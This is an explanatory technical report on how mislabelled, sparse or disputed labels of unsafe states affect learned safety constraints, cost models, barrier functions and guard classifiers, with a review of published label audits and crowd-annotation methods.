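# How wrong, sparse and disputed labels of unsafe states affect AI safety constraints

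## What is a safety constraint, and where do its labels come from?

A safety constraint is a limit that an AI system must respect while it pursues its objective. A delivery robot should be fast but must not run into people, and a chatbot should be helpful but must not explain how to make a nerve agent. Engineers can write some limits down directly, such as the largest torque a robot's joint can bear or the altitudes at which a drone may fly. But nobody has a formula for which advice is harmful, or what speed is too fast for the weather. In those cases, developers gather examples, have people or programs label each one safe or unsafe, and train a model to tell the two groups apart.

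Each mark is a label. In this report, an "unsafe state" is anything the constraint should forbid, whether a situation, an action, a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run) or a piece of text. Labels can be wrong or too few, and careful people can disagree about them. A constraint built on such labels may still be reliable, because many learning methods tolerate a good deal of bad data, and the damage depends on how the system uses the labels.

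### Penalties and constraints

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The easy way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. But if a shortcut earns ten points and the collision it causes loses eight, the agent still gains two points by taking it. A constraint instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour that applies however much reward the agent could earn by exceeding it.

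Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their examples, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is π/6, where sin x just reaches it. The penalty version replaces the limit with a fixed weight k and minimises cos x + k·sin x. When k is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. When k is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be and cos x is at its largest. No value of k gives π/6. The example is artificial, but the same thing can happen in any problem that is not convex (roughly, one whose trade-off curve bends away from the point where both quantities are low), including training a neural network.

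Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability. A developer who wants no unsafe responses from a language model, but enforces this with a penalty, may get a model that produces a few of them in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, with no record that anyone agreed to the trade. Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

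### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of a constraint on an agent is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a ceiling on the total:

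$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,u_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and s_t and u_t are the state and action at step t. The reward function is r. The cost function c is, in the simplest case, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. 𝔼 denotes an average over the runs that the policy produces, and d is the budget. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

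The budget applies to the average across runs, so nine runs with no unsafe steps and a tenth with 250 would meet a budget of 25. When even one violation is too many, designers require the limit to hold at every step. For example, a car must always keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard limits are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a separate filter.

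Many algorithms solve the averaged problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the weight on cost. The agent maximises r − λc, and after each round the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost exceeded d and lowers it if the measured cost was below d. This is still a penalty, but its weight keeps adjusting until the measured total meets the limit. If developers learned c from faulty labels, the algorithm will bring the wrong quantity under the limit.

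### Where a learned boundary is used, and who labels it

One use of the learned boundary is as the cost function in training. In simulated benchmarks, the simulator usually supplies the cost at every step, but real supervision is rarely that detailed. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies the case where a supervisor only accepts or rejects a whole trajectory, or a stretch of it, without saying which step was at fault. Most of its experiments generate these labels from the simulator's hidden cost, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per run, and a small additional study uses human feedback.

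For language models, the learned cost function is called a cost model. The term comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes a model towards answers people prefer. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers to the same prompt by how harmful they were. The cost model learns from both kinds of label, and gives positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin.

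In a sister project, *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) employed more than 70 crowdworkers, who produced 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, a little over three labels per pair. The workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time when they ranked answers by harmlessness, so the kind of question raters are asked affects how much they agree. A cost model can also steer a finished language model without retraining. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several complete answers and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They set λ beforehand on a small batch of prompts so that the average cost meets the budget.

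In robotics the boundary more often takes the form of a barrier function, which assigns every state a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. When a planner proposes an action, a filter checks that the number would not fall too quickly, and the allowed rate of fall shrinks as the state nears the edge. If the action fails, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes. Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, learned such a function without a human rater. Their simulated robot carried a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. Every point where a beam hit an obstacle became an unsafe example, and a point a fixed distance back along the same beam became a safe one.

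Distance to an obstacle is a poor guide at speed, though. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not crashed, but no braking or steering will save it. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, therefore label a state safe only if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre, within the limits of the brakes and steering, still avoids the collision. Their filter removed all 12 unsafe runs that a racing planner produced on 200 unseen simulated layouts. (The comparison is between the planner with and without the filter, so it does not isolate the benefit of the better labels.)

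People have to label some failures themselves. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, so they labelled the camera images from 1,300 recorded trajectories by hand. They marked only visible failures, and an algorithm then computed the earlier states from which a spill was already unavoidable. In a related simulated task with toppling blocks, the computed boundary detected the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier of visible failures detected it only at step 28, when they lay flat.

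The remaining use is the guard classifier, a separate model that judges the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks what it finds unsafe. Each label applies to a single prompt or response and often comes from another model. For the guard in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several larger language models voted on how to label unlabelled examples. Measured against a small set of human labels, the votes scored above 0.9 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. In *DT-Guard* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues had a language model relabel nearly two million existing examples. They sent human experts only the examples where the model contradicted the original label and did so again in three further tries. Both teams also added a third label to safe and unsafe, "controversial" in Qwen3Guard and "borderline" in DT-Guard, for text on which safety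 policies differ or the votes are inconclusive.

### How a label goes wrong

That third label suggests a distinction that is lost when label error is reported as a single figure. Low and colleagues show why fixed rules fail with the example of a car that briefly leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This is sensible at low speed on an empty road, but may be reckless at high speed or in bad weather. Suppose a company shows raters clips of such swerves and asks whether each one was acceptable.

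Some labels are wrong because the rater made a mistake. For example, she may overlook a cyclist in the next lane and mark a car's swerve as acceptable when it was unacceptable by her own standard. She would change the label if she watched the clip again more carefully. In such cases there is a right answer, and raters can get closer to it by paying more attention.

Suppose two raters have all the facts but disagree about the rule. One thinks a driver may cross the line to avoid a pothole whenever the road is clear, and the other thinks only an imminent collision justifies crossing. Their label is contested, and showing them the clip again won't resolve it. If the company settles the label by majority vote, it chooses a standard, perhaps without noticing.

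Labels are sparse when nobody has labelled the case in question. The data may contain no clip of a deer in fog, or a rater may have rejected a ten-minute drive as a whole without recording which swerve was the problem. The learned constraint's output for such cases is a guess. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) describes how this can go wrong when a barrier function is used to fill in its own missing labels. If the training data do not cover a state, they probably do not cover the states one step away from it either, so the model's predictions for those neighbours are not evidence. The paper proposes labelling a state safe only when some action leads from it to a state already seen and known to be safe.

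The opposite approach, treating unfamiliar states as unsafe, also causes problems. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) examined a rule that applies different actions in states an expert visited and labels the resulting states unsafe. On a balancing pendulum, many of those states were very close to ones the expert had passed through safely. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) took the rule to its extreme and found that nearby states received contradictory labels, which may explain why the resulting filter performed poorly.

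### Counting the errors

When a true answer exists, a label can be wrong in two ways. A missed hazard is an unsafe state recorded or judged as safe, and a false alarm is a safe state recorded or judged as unsafe. Both terms apply to the labels and to the constraint learned from them, but label errors and constraint errors should not be confused, since a learned constraint can make mistakes even when every label is right. In a simulated driving test by Nakamura and colleagues, the simulator labelled each image from the car's true position, yet the learned filter still missed about 1.4% of the truly unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 2.7% of the safe ones.

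For labels, a is the share of safe states labelled unsafe, and m is the share of unsafe states labelled safe. Suppose raters label 1,000 clips of swerves, of which 950 are acceptable and 50 are not. If they wrongly reject 19 of the acceptable clips and wrongly pass 10 of the unacceptable ones, a is 2% and m is 20%. The overall error rate is 2.9%, which looks low even though a fifth of the hazards are labelled safe.

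The simplest assumption about such errors is class-conditional noise, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines as noise whose probability depends only on the true class. For example, every unacceptable swerve might have the same 20% chance of being labeled acceptable, whatever the clip looks like. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance varies from case to case within a class, as when raters overlook the cyclist more often at dusk. Distance-based labels for a fast car also have instance-dependent noise, because the hazards they miss are concentrated at high speed. Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some datasets when the noise came from blurred or otherwise degraded inputs, but coped with a comparable amount of noise from fallible raters, so the amount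 of noise alone is a weak guide to the harm it does.

For labels to carry information, a and m must sum to less than one, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires this at every state, not just on average. If a were 30% and m were 70%, raters would reject 30% of the good swerves and 30% of the bad ones, so their labels would not help tell the two apart. Contested labels do not fit this scheme until someone picks a standard, because without one there is no true class to compare them with.

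### Is a constraint more sensitive than an ordinary classifier?

Ordinary classifiers can tolerate a lot of label noise. If every label flips with the same probability, below one half, the better of two classifiers still disagrees with the noisy labels less often on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains how this lets a learner find a good classifier, given enough noisy labels.

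A constraint compares a total with a fixed number, so it needs accurate totals as well as the right ordering. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. If 3% of safe steps are labelled unsafe, a run with no unsafe steps has a recorded cost of about 30 and fails. If instead the labels miss a fifth of the unsafe steps, a run with 31 of them has a recorded cost of just under 25 and passes. An agent in training also influences which states it encounters, whereas an image classifier has no influence over which photographs it is given. The agent moves towards states where reward is high and recorded cost is low, and some of those may be hazards that the labels missed.

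Other considerations point the opposite way. A false alarm by a learned filter may only slow the system down. Designers can tighten the budget, or weight false alarms and missed hazards unequally, as Srinivasan and colleagues did when they tolerated some false alarms by the learned barrier but no missed hazards among its training examples. Errors scattered thinly among many correct labels may also average out without moving the boundary. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether a constraint is the more fragile of the two, and under which kinds of label fault.

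## How many safety labels are wrong?

Researchers estimate how many safety labels are wrong through label audits, in which they re-examine an existing dataset and record how many of its labels a second judge rejects. The результат is an estimate because nobody has the true labels. Audits of safety data published since 2023 report rejection rates from 0.5% to more than 27%. These rates vary with the quality of the dataset, but they also depend heavily on which labels the auditors checked and who judged them.

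The approach predates its use on safety data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the test sets of ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They had a classifier predict each example's label without training on that example. They used the confident predictions that contradicted the given labels to estimate how many labels in each class were wrong, then flagged that many examples, starting with the strongest contradictions. Five crowdworkers judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was judged. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

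The crowdworkers agreed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong, with a range from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of 50 million doodles. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the classifier had not flagged. But some of the labels counted as errors may not be errors. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where a lukewarm review may have no correct label, the workers rejected 725 labels, but in 552 of those cases no other answer won a majority either. Northcutt and colleagues also found a few cases in which all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

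### Estimating error from neighbouring labels

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues audited eleven datasets for training harmless language models. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that people rated separately for toxicity, insult, threat and four other qualities. Two are BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, the question-and-answer collections that supply labels for cost models. The last two come from the AI company Anthropic. In Anthropic Harmless, people marked the less harmful of two conversations, and in Anthropic Red-Team, they tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and scored the result.

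Their method estimates the noise rates without any true labels. A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. For each text, the method finds the two most similar texts in the dataset and assumes that all three have the same true label. Any disagreement among the three recorded labels must then come from labelling errors. Let q be the share of texts that are truly unsafe, and let a and m be the noise rates as before. If the errors are independent, the chances that one label is "unsafe", that two neighbouring labels both are, and that all three are, come to:

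$$P_1=(1-q)\,a+q\,(1-m)$$

$$P_2=(1-q)\,a^2+q\,(1-m)^2$$

$$P_3=(1-q)\,a^3+q\,(1-m)^3$$

Counting labels gives the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations in three unknowns. Suppose 24% of labels are "unsafe", 13.6% of neighbouring pairs are both "unsafe", and 10.3% of triples are all "unsafe". Then q is 20%, a is 10% and m is 20%. The only other solution swaps the two classes, making a 80% and m 90%, and is ruled out if a and m must sum to less than one. Real counts never fit the equations perfectly, so the method searches for the values that fit best.

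Zhu and colleagues ranked each label by how much support it had from the labels of neighbouring examples. They flagged the least supported labels in each class, up to the number that the estimated noise rates implied. On average they flagged and changed 6.16% of labels, from 2.22% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.11% for Anthropic Harmless. People did not verify most of these changes, so 6.16% is the share of labels that an algorithm rejected. It is also an unweighted average of eleven figures, and it falls to about 4.5% without the two Anthropic datasets.

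Both Anthropic figures partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Anthropic Harmless records only which of two conversations is less harmful. They split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both might be harmful. Their estimator then put a at 49.8% and m at 50.2%. The two sum to one, which means that the labels carried no information, and Zhu and colleagues mainly blame the splitting. In Anthropic Red-Team, where they flagged 12.36%, people had scored whole conversations, and Zhu and colleagues copied each score to every exchange in the conversation. In one flagged exchange, labelled "harmful", a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what sort of help. Probably no rater judged that exchange by itself, and copying the sparse conversation-level label to it made the label wrong.

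The estimated noise rates are much higher than the shares of labels that the cleaning algorithm changed. For BeaverTails, the estimates were 15.4% for a and 11.1% for m, so the overall error rate must lie between the two. The algorithm changed only 6.96% of labels, and the estimates afterwards were still 8.2% and 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their cleaning is cautious. But the estimates may also be too high, because similar texts can differ in whether they are safe. For example, a question about getting into your own locked car has nearly the same words as one about getting into someone else's, and the method counts an error even if raters label both correctly.

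The estimate for toxicity in Civil Comments cannot be right for the whole dataset. It puts a, the share of safe comments labelled toxic, at 29.7%, and m, the share of toxic comments labelled safe, at 22.7%. The other 77.3% of toxic comments would be labelled toxic, so at least 29.7% of all comments would carry that label, but the actual share is about 14%. The estimator may have run on a sample with more toxic comments; otherwise, its assumption about neighbours has failed. The assumption that errors are independent can also fail, but this makes the method miss errors. For example, if raters regularly overlook the same coded insult, the neighbouring labels agree with each other and the method detects no problem.

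Human review widens the range further. In-house annotators relabelled 1,000 of the flagged toxicity labels and 1,000 random labels that the algorithm had not flagged. They rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the others. The algorithm had flagged 4.82% of the dataset, so the estimated error rate is about 5% if every flag counts as an error, 2% if only confirmed flags count, and 20% if the unflagged labels that the annotators would reject count as well. The highest figure probably includes many comments for which the annotators only used a different threshold for toxicity, since the dataset labels a comment toxic when as few as 30% of its raters did.

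### New judges for old labels

Later audits rely more on new judgements, often by language models. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired responses with a record of which one a person preferred. The dataset covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so not every error in it concerns safety. Song and colleagues showed a language model each pair and measured the probability it gave to the response the person had chosen. They then repeated the measurement several times, each time first showing the model one similar record from the dataset as a worked example. They flagged a record if the examples shifted the probability unusually far in either direction, compared with the shifts for neighbouring records.

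Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test split. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged record with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either preference was reversed. It confirmed 191 errors, or 2.2% of the test split. Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to two judges from other companies, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38, or 0.4% of the split. The three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

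As with Civil Comments, the unflagged labels matter more than the flagged ones. Gemini judged the flagged record's label wrong in 31.5% of cases, but it also judged the label wrong for 18.4% of records picked at random. If that rate held for the whole test split, about 1,570 labels would be wrong by Gemini's standard. The true number may be lower, because Gemini always saw a record next to the neighbour that contradicted it most, which may have made it more likely to judge the label wrong. Song and colleagues point out that three other language models also disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of the test split overall. They concede that the models and the judges may share the same biases, which weakens this evidence.

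In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students label prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard classifiers, without seeing the original labels. The students used a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which the researchers then reduced to safe or harmful. The resulting labels matched the originals for 72.5% of the prompts.

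The paper's text describes the remainder as 15.2% of prompts originally marked safe that the students judged harmful, and 12.3% of originally harmful prompts that they judged safe. Despite this wording, both figures appear to be shares of all prompts, because they and the 72.5% sum to 100%, and the accompanying chart gives percentages of all prompts. The breakdown by type of prompt fits this reading. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which hide a request inside a story or a role-play, and for 7.0% of the others. Adversarial prompts made up 70.1% of the sample, so the weighted average is 15.2%. Neither 15.2% nor 12.3% is therefore a noise rate. If the students had judged exactly half the prompts harmful, for example, m would be about 30% and a about 25%.

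The 27.5% disagreement also applies only to difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, not to the whole dataset. To find these prompts, Ferrao and colleagues trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English data and kept only prompts to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Labels for obvious cases are presumably more accurate, but the difficult cases determine where a constraint's boundary lies.

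### Audits by the people who build guards and benchmarks

Some audits come from teams with a stake in the result. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a guard that their company, FutureAGI, built from public and some private datasets. They found that many of the original labels came from spotting keywords without regard to context, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each item and propose a new label, and checked samples of the proposals themselves. The proposed labels differed from 20.90% of the 48,218 original text labels and 20.33% of the 17,004 original image labels.

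Gemini changed 9,738 text labels from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. Judged by Gemini's standard, the published class totals roughly imply that a was 36% and m 1.6% if they describe the data after relabelling, or 27% and 3% if they describe the data before it. A cost model that reproduced the original labels would assign a cost to roughly a third of the texts Gemini judged safe. For images, Gemini proposed 2,104 changes from unsafe to safe and 1,353 from safe to unsafe. Avinash and colleagues had decided to keep every unsafe label on an image, so the 2,104 changes should not have taken effect. The original labels may have contained many false alarms, or Gemini may have been too lenient. The guard's own builders checked samples, which only partly rules out leniency.

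The lowest error rate comes from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which presents 1,000 simulated runs of AI agents that use software tools. Each run is labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. Five members of the research team audited every run, with two reviewers examining each one and a third settling any disagreement. They changed five labels, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, for an error rate of 0.5%.

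The rate is low partly because a planning program decided whether each run would be safe or unsafe before other programs wrote it, and filters then removed runs that did not fit their labels. The reviewers could also see the label and decided only whether the run supported it, which is an easier test for a label to pass than a fresh judgement. The more detailed labels needed more correction. Across 129 unsafe runs, the reviewers made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that resulted. When three independent annotators labelled 50 unsafe runs themselves, they matched the corrected labels 84.7% of the time on the source of risk and on the harm, and 67.3% of the time on the way the agent failed. Li and colleagues did not publish a similar test of the safe and unsafe verdicts.

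*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier that detects unsafe prompts. Its developers tested the classifier on public benchmarks, then reviewed 1,420 cases in which it disagreed with the benchmark label. They judged each case by the written policy they had used to generate the classifier's training data. They concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier in 648, and left the other 41 open as controversial.

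The builders' verdicts depended strongly on the type of disagreement. When a prompt was labeled harmful in a benchmark but the guard had let it through, they judged the label wrong 77% of the time. Their examples of wrong labels include requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination. When the guard had blocked a prompt labeled safe, they judged the label wrong only 3% of the time. After they corrected the labels, the share of harmful prompts missed by the smaller version of the guard fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

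The builders stood to benefit from this finding, because each benchmark label they overturned removed an error from their product's record. They also judged the labels by the same policy that had shaped the guard's answers. That policy covers requests for harmful help and does not count plain abuse directed at a chatbot as harmful, so a benchmark that labels abusive language as harmful may be applying its own rule correctly. The builders looked only at disagreements, so they would have missed any prompt that the guard and the benchmark both got wrong, and the result is not an error rate for the benchmarks. However, they accepted that 97% of the guard's apparent false alarms were its own mistakes, so they were probably not excusing every failure.

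### Missed hazards or false alarms?

Most of these audits report whether the wrong labels mark unsafe items as safe or safe items as unsafe. The audit of HH-RLHF does not, because that dataset's labels rank two responses without marking either as safe or unsafe.

| Labels audited | Judge | Missed hazards in the labels | False alarms in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, 1,000 flagged toxicity labels | In-house annotators | 342 | 73 |
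| WildGuardMix, difficult prompts | Six students | 15.2% of prompts | 12.3% of prompts |
| Protect, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 341 | 9,738 |
| Protect, images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,353 | 2,104 |
| ATBench | Five of its creators | 1 | 4 |
| HaloGuard's benchmarks, disputed cases only | The guard's builders | about 15 | about 715 |

(The last row is a calculation from the rounded percentages.)

Whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed hazards seems to depend on how the labels were made. Keyword spotting produces false alarms, such as flagging a novel because it mentions a bomb. Adversarial prompts lead to missed hazards because they hide a harmful request behind an innocent story. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that this disguise misled the automated labelling of WildGuardMix more than it misled their students. In both cases the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text, so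 the noise is instance-dependent and no single pair of false-alarm and miss rates fits the whole dataset.

Raw counts can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other. In Civil Comments, the confirmed flags for missed hazards amount to only about 1.6% of all comments. But toxic comments are rare, so by this count about 11% of them carry a safe label, while only about 0.4% of safe comments carry a toxic one. (The calculation leaves out the errors among unflagged labels, whose direction is unknown.)

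### From disagreement to error

All these figures count disagreements between a label and an auditor, and the auditor can be wrong. Suppose the original labels are wrong at rate e and the auditor at rate u, and that their errors are independent. With two possible labels, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$D=e\,(1-u)+u\,(1-e)$$

If the labels are perfect, e is zero and D equals u, so the audit measures the auditor's own error rate. For example, Li and colleagues tested a range of language models on ATBench's audited runs, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 76.4% of the verdicts. If the team had used that model as the auditor, they would have reported about 236 wrong labels instead of five.

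If several auditors label the same cases, one can estimate their error rate from how often they disagree, and correct for it. Two auditors who each err independently at rate u disagree at rate 2u(1 − u). The students who relabelled WildGuardMix had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If safe and harmful prompts were about equally common, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, not much less than the 27.5% on which they disagreed with the original labels. This implies an error rate of about 13% for the students (u) and about 20% for the original labels (e). On this estimate, more than a quarter of the apparent error in the original labels was due to the students' mistakes.

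The correction works only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the original rater's. If the same cover story fools both, they agree on a wrong label and the audit misses it. For the same reason, three language models that reject the same label in HH-RLHF are not three independent confirmations that it is wrong. To judge whether a label is wrong, an auditor also needs the rule the original raters were supposed to follow, and a separate category for cases the rule does not settle. An audit that applies a different rule, as HaloGuard's did, measures how much the two rules differ.

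The choice of which labels to check matters as much as the choice of judge. To estimate an error rate, auditors need to check either a random sample of all the labels, or the flagged labels plus a random sample of the unflagged ones. They should also hide the original labels from the judges and report results by class so that readers can work out a and m. None of these audits does all three. Ferrao and colleagues hid the labels but chose difficult prompts. Two audits, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Song and colleagues, did sample labels that their algorithms had not flagged, and in each the judges rejected nearly a fifth of those labels.

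Auditors can check some labels, such as whether a robot hit a wall, without relying on anyone's opinion. The audits described here cover only text, images and transcripts, where such facts are scarce. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing which labels train a better classifier. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts, once with the original WildGuardMix labels and once with the students' labels. Its average F1 score on two other datasets was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. The gain suggests the students' labels were somewhat better, although raters also labeled those two datasets.

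## Why do raters disagree about what is unsafe?

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they hold different standards. Researchers who collect labels from crowds have long differed over which explanation to start from. Some assume each item has one true label and estimate how often each rater gives it. Others treat the spread of answers as information about the item, for example that a sentence is ambiguous.

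### One true label, or a spread of answers

The best-known method that assumes a single true label comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each person who took a patient's history made errors, even though nobody knew the true answers. Applied to safety labels, the method gives each rater j her own noise rates, a_j for false alarms and m_j for missed hazards.

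The method starts with a rough guess of p_i, the probability that item i is unsafe, and improves it by alternating between two calculations. A simple starting value is the share of raters who called the item unsafe. If two of three raters label a clip of a swerving car as unsafe, p_i starts at two thirds.

Next come the error rates, which the method estimates by counting in fractions. The clip counts as two thirds of an unsafe clip and one third of a safe one. The rater who accepted it therefore gets two thirds of a missed hazard on her record, and the two who rejected it get a third of a false alarm each. Adding up these fractions over all the items a rater labelled gives

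$$m_j=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\text{ said safe}}p_i}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad a_j=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\text{ said unsafe}}(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The average of all the p_i gives q, the estimated share of items that are unsafe. With q and the error rates in hand, the method recalculates each p_i by Bayes' rule:

$$p_i=\frac{q\,U_i}{q\,U_i+(1-q)\,S_i}$$

U_i is the probability that the raters would give the labels they gave if the item were unsafe. It is the product of 1 − m_j for each rater who said "unsafe" and m_j for each rater who said "safe". S_i is the probability of the same labels if the item were safe, which is the product of a_j for each "unsafe" and 1 − a_j for each "safe". The new p_i are used to recalculate the error rates, and the two calculations repeat until the values stop changing much. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

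*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) has an example in which the method gives a different answer from the majority vote. In terms of safety labels, a fifth of all items are unsafe, and two raters call an item unsafe while a third calls it safe. The first two have false-alarm rates of 40% and 30% and miss rates of 25% and 35%. The third is more accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%. The probability of getting these three labels is U_i = 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 ≈ 0.049 if the item is unsafe, and S_i = 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.096 if it is safe. Since only a fifth of all items are unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is about 11%.

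Passonneau and Carpenter also applied the method to a real labelling task, choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Trained students had agreed poorly on many of the 45 words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from untrained crowdworkers. For 42 of the words, the method assigned a label with a probability above 99% to at least 80% of the sentences. Final labels can therefore be reliable even when raters often disagree, provided the method's assumptions hold.

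*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states those assumptions: each rater behaves consistently, and raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Contested labels break the second assumption. Suppose seven of ten raters accept crossing the line to avoid a pothole on a clear road and three reject it, with the same split on every such clip. The method will usually assign the three a high false-alarm rate and give the swerves a probability of being safe close to 1. Its output does not show that the raters disagree about the rule.

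A later extension called GLAD accounts for how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD sets the probability that a rater is right at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. When β is close to zero, even an able rater is right only about half the time. But the formula still only works if each item has a right answer, so it would record the pothole clips as difficult even though the raters find them easy and disagree about them.

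Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that each example has a single true label. They developed their approach, CrowdTruth, from a task in which workers read medical sentences and chose how two highlighted terms were related. In one sentence, a shortage of antibiotics during the Second World War led to the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some workers inferred that antibiotics treat typhus, although the sentence does not state this. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the sentence is unclear, and that a training set should record this ambiguity instead of forcing a choice.

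CrowdTruth does so by counting the votes for each possible label and dividing each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. For the pothole clip, "acceptable" scores 7/√(7² + 3²), or 0.92, and "unacceptable" scores 0.39. The higher score is the item's clarity, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0.71 when they split evenly between two labels. When raters split between two labels, clarity is higher than the top label's share of the votes, so it overstates their agreement. Aroyo and Welty give unclear items less weight when they train and test a classifier.

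To catch careless workers, the early version of CrowdTruth sets aside the least clear sentences, then flags any worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and agrees little with any other worker. The three raters who reject the pothole swerve would not be flagged, because they agree with each other. Later versions may protect them less. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes a score that multiplies a worker's agreement with the crowd by her agreement with other workers. Ambiguous items count for less, but a small faction can still score low on both measures. In *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), worker quality, item clarity and label ambiguity all depend on one another, since any of them can cause a disagreement.

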